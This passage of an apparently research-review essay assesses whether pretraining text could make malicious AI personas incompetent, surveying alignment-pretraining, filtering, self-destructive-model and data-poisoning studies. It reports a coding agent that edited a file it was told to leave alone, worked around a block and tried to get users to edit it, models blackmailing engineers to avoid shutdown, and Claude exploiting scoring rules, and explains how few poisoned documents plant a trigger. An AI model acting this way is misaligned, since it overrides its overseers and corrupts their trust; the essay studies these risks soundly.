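A model answers these questions by picking a letter. In the successor question, it never has to design a successor, write the code or fool an evaluator, so how often it picks the disloyal successor doesn't show whether it could build one. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their results reflect "propensities rather than execution".

They measured competence separately, with seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49%, the model with aligned examples throughout averaged 45%, and those with aligned examples added later averaged 47%. Accuracy on easy science questions fell from 85% to 74% when the examples appeared throughout, but scores for following instructions stayed the same.

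Misaligned examples lowered scores by a similar amount, to averages of 46% to 49%. So training on text about misaligned AIs neither made the models noticeably more capable nor disabled them. But the models weren't playing a malicious character in these tests, and the proposal predicts a loss of skill only when they are.

The synthetic documents weren't designed to produce such a loss either. They showed AIs choosing good or bad actions, but the bad actions didn't systematically fail. So the experiment shows that text can affect which character a model plays, but leaves open whether text can affect how well it plays that character.

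### How much later training undoes

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining text has limited influence on a model's values. The group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems turn against their developers. Critics had suggested that publishing such stories could teach AIs to act them out.

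Kokotajlo's team thinks post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude mostly acts like the helpful assistant Anthropic trained it to be, although fictional robots are often nothing like that. It even seems to share Anthropic's interest in animal welfare, which most web text doesn't reflect. The team also expects reinforcement learning on difficult problems to become more important and to produce a drive to succeed that doesn't come from any story. They describe a Replit coding agent that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When Replit blocked its access, the agent looked for ways around the block and finally tried to persuade users to edit the file for it.

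They also discuss an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on invented documents about its behaviour, some of which said that Claude often cheats on tasks by exploiting the scoring rule. Training on these made Claude cheat more, but even simple post-training greatly reduced the effect. They add that any one story is a tiny part of the training data, and that developers could filter out harmful stories if they turned out to matter. If bad stories do make AIs behave worse, good stories should make them behave better.

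Anthropic has since put more weight on pretraining text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier tests in which models from several companies sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), Anthropic now thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner wrote an early essay on the idea that such text could be a problem, but in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he says the idea is still "pretty hypothetical".

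The controlled experiments gave different results on how long the effect lasts. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, it survived post-training on two million conversations and then a further 730 million tokens of ordinary questions and code. But they did not use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which is a large part of how leading companies now train their models.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on the same amount of misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training. On the original two-choice questions, the versions still differed in the expected order, though by less than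 before. In more realistic conversations, the aligned and misaligned versions mostly behaved alike, and on agent tasks no version was clearly better. In one test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, the version trained on misaligned documents did best.

These results support Kokotajlo's team on agents, although OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few. They also weaken the proposal. If heavy reinforcement learning can undo what a model learned about how AIs behave, it could probably undo a lesson that malicious AIs are incompetent, especially if the training rewarded a malicious character for competent work. The three versions also scored about the same on science and programming tests, though again none was playing a malicious role.

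### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering is more promising when the target is knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on 550 billion tokens after removing text about biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. A program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. One version of the filter deleted all of these, about 8% of the main corpus. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored the harmless ones.

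The researchers tested for the missing knowledge with a public set of questions about laboratory techniques and viruses, which stand in for more dangerous information. Many of these questions are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, against 25% for random guessing. So they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

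The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models still resisted relearning after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a leading safeguard of the earlier type. O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms. They think the greater obstacle for an attacker may be finding good text, since the public question set and its training documents cost more than $200,000 to make.

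Supplying the information in the prompt got around the filter. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract, much as earlier models answered questions about rare facts when they could read the right Wikipedia passage. A different safeguard, which disrupts the network's internal activity on dangerous topics, prevented the models from using the abstracts this way. But no combination of defences held up when the models were both trained further and given a helpful passage.

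So rarity in the training text can limit an agent's competence when the agent depends on specialised knowledge and cannot look it up. But the filtered model lacks this knowledge in every role, whether it plays a helpful doctor or a terrorist. The proposal would take the knowledge away only from the terrorist.

A general skill would also be much harder to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise scientific facts because a model learns them from a small number of documents. They contrast this with tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which need no precise knowledge. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer. A model learns planning and persuasion from text throughout the corpus, including histories, novels, business advice and chess commentary. If a developer deleted enough of it to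 stop the model from planning well as a villain, the model would presumably plan badly as an assistant too.

### Trying to connect harm with failure

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, which is somewhat closer to making dangerous characters foolish. They had another model rewrite scientific documents to include errors, some subtle and some obvious. They expected training on these documents to deepen the ignorance that filtering had produced, but the filtered models often scored better afterwards. The false documents still contained the vocabulary of biology, which may have helped the models guess. The errors were also invented separately for each document, so they may not have added up to a consistent false belief.

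Training a model on thousands of stories about incompetent evil AIs could backfire. A story that shows a plan failing has to describe the plan, and a capable model might learn the plan along with the failure. If the story explains the mistake, the model might even learn how to avoid it.

Researchers have built a more direct connection between harm and failure, using a training method instead of stories. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, wanted a model that would break if somebody retrained it on harmful examples. Their method uses gradients, which tell a training program how to adjust each parameter. Let h be the gradient for harmful examples and b the gradient for ordinary ones. A small training step of size η on harmful examples then changes the penalty on ordinary text by about

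−η × |h| × |b| × cos(h, b)

The cosine is positive if the two gradients point in similar directions and negative if they point in opposite ones. In most models, learning to give harmful answers does little damage to ordinary abilities. Wang and colleagues trained the model to make the cosine negative, so each step towards better harmful answers also makes it worse at ordinary text. They added a second term that increases the number of steps an attacker needs, so more damage builds up.

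Tests of the method used models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters. Before any harmful retraining, the models still performed well on legitimate tasks. After a small amount of it, they remained mostly harmless. After a large amount, their general abilities collapsed and they became useless for any purpose.

This shows that a model's competence can depend on its staying harmless, at least under the kind of retraining in these tests. But the collapse happens only when somebody changes the model's parameters, so a prompt that asks for a villain would not trigger it. The method also acts directly on the network, and nobody has shown that any selection of pretraining text would have the same effect.

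### How little text it takes to instil a behaviour

A developer who wanted malicious characters to fail might not need much text. Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful documents into a training corpus, has found that very small amounts can change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tried to make models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. At every size, 100 documents were too few and 250 were enough, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

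The constant number fits the earlier results on model size fairly well. In the experiment with invented biographies, a model ten times larger could learn facts about 14 times rarer. If the corpus also grows tenfold, the larger model needs nearly the same number of occurrences of a fact, about 0.7 times as many as before. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models of 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of data. Making malicious text rarer could therefore become less effective as models grow, unless the developer removes nearly all of it.

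The effect can fade with further training. Souly and colleagues taught a model to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior. How long it lasted depended on how the examples had been mixed into the earlier training, but the researchers could not find a clear rule.

Adding harmless text can also strengthen an unwanted behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reused the archaic bird names that had given an earlier model a nineteenth-century character. Training on 600 examples in which a user named Michael got an archaic bird name in reply seldom brought out the character on its own. After the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users got modern names, one model adopted the character in 72% of its answers to Michael, up from 8%. It rarely did so for anyone else.

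When every example involves both Michael and an archaic bird name, the model can treat the old-fashioned style as part of the bird-naming task. The added examples show the same task done in a modern style for other people, so Michael's name explains the style better. The number of original examples still mattered. With only 100 of them, a second model adopted the character in 8% of its answers. Clarke and colleagues saw a smaller effect with misaligned behaviour, which rose from 7% to 16% under one kind of prompt and stayed the same under an ordinary one.

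Adding many examples of good AIs to a corpus might not stop a model from learning from the few bad ones. If some cue reliably separated the two groups, the good examples could teach the model more precisely when to play the bad character. But a developer could also use the contrast between the groups to teach the model that only malicious AIs are incompetent.

### Why a habit is easier to instil than a skill

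The behaviours in these experiments are simple. A model that can already write German only has to learn to switch to it after a certain phrase, and a few hundred examples can teach that. Producing gibberish takes even less ability. Biological knowledge is different because the model has to learn each fact from data. Souly and colleagues taught their models a behaviour with about 420,000 tokens, while about 300 million tokens were not enough to make up for the knowledge the filtered models lacked. The comparison is rough because the first figure comes from pretraining and the second from later training, but the second is about 700 times larger.

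Nobody knows how the amount of data needed to instil a behaviour grows with the behaviour's difficulty. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that behaves maliciously, hides this during tests and tries to pass the behaviour on to its successor. People usually say this would be hard to instil, but researchers have no agreed way to measure how hard. A commenter adds that the model's abilities limit what data can do, since no amount of clever data will make a model scheme if it is incapable of scheming.

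Draganov and colleagues also found that the examples' share of the training data mattered more than their number when the goal was to give a model a general fondness for something, such as a country or a politician. Another commenter suggests that ordinary text counteracts a broad change like this, but not a habit that depends on a rare phrase, because ordinary text never contains the phrase. A belief that malicious characters are fools would be a broad change, and every clever villain in the corpus would counteract it.

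Suppose a developer overcame this and taught a model to do bad work whenever it played a malicious AI. That could take little training, because the model would only have to learn when to perform badly. But the skill would still be in the network for the helpful assistant to use. In their review of earlier work, O'Brien and colleagues note that training on a small number of examples effectively brings out hidden abilities. The filtered models resisted training for so long because they had no such ability hidden in them.

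The proposal therefore faces a dilemma. If the model never learns a skill, neither the villains it plays nor the assistant will have it. But once the model has learned the skill for the assistant, a prompt or a little training may make it available to a villain too.

### An experiment on the proposal itself

Nobody appears to have tested whether a model becomes less competent when it plays a type of character that is rare or usually foolish in its training text. A researcher could test this by training several models, similar to those of Tice and colleagues, that differ only in about 1% of their text. For one model, that 1% would describe malicious AIs that fail through stupidity, and for another, malicious AIs that are brilliant. A third would train on text with the malicious AIs filtered out, and a fourth on ordinary text. A fifth would train on stories about foolish AIs with a morally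 neutral trait, such as a love of gardening. If the fifth model was incompetent when playing an AI that loves gardening, as the first was when playing a malicious one, the cause would be an association that any trait can acquire, not one specific to malice.

All the models would then attempt the same tasks in several roles. The tasks, such as mathematics problems, short programs and chess puzzles, should be harmless, easy to score and difficult enough that scores can rise or fall. The role descriptions should all be the same length, because irrelevant details in a persona can lower accuracy. One role should be a rare but kindly character, to separate the effect of malice from that of an unfamiliar role. Another model or a human reader should check that each model is playing its character, since one that drops the role and answers as the assistant would seem unaffected by it.

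These invented results show how to read the outcome.

| Role | Model trained on ordinary text | Model trained on foolish malicious AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI | 60% | 59% |
| Malicious AI | 57% | 40% |
| Brilliant malicious AI | 58% | 57% |

The malicious role lowers the second model's score by 19 points and the first model's by only 3, so the special text accounts for a loss of 16 points. With 2,000 problems per role, chance would move each score by about one point, so a loss that large would be easy to detect. In this example, however, adding the word "brilliant" to the prompt restores nearly all of those 16 points, so the safeguard would fail against any user who thought to add it.

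The researcher would also need to find out whether the skill was missing or merely unused. One way is to train the malicious character on a few hundred correct solutions, give the same training to a model that never learned the skill because a filter removed it from the training data, and compare how quickly their scores improve. If the malicious character improved much faster, it had the skill all along. Repeating the tests after reinforcement learning would show whether the loss in performance survives the kind of training that leading developers use.

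A dangerous agent has to carry out long plans, so besides giving single answers, the models should play games such as Mafia and complete tasks with many dependent steps. Models with 7 billion parameters may be too weak for this. Larger models would also make a better test because they learn more from rare text, and might learn to play a competent villain from the few examples that a filter missed.

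Training five models for the basic version would cost around $175,000, based on Tice and colleagues' estimate that each of theirs cost about $35,000. Adding the special text only at the end of pretraining would cost much less, because all the models could share the earlier stages. Tice and colleagues have also released their models, so anyone could begin by giving the filtered and unfiltered ones the same mathematics problems, having them play first a helpful AI and then a malicious one.
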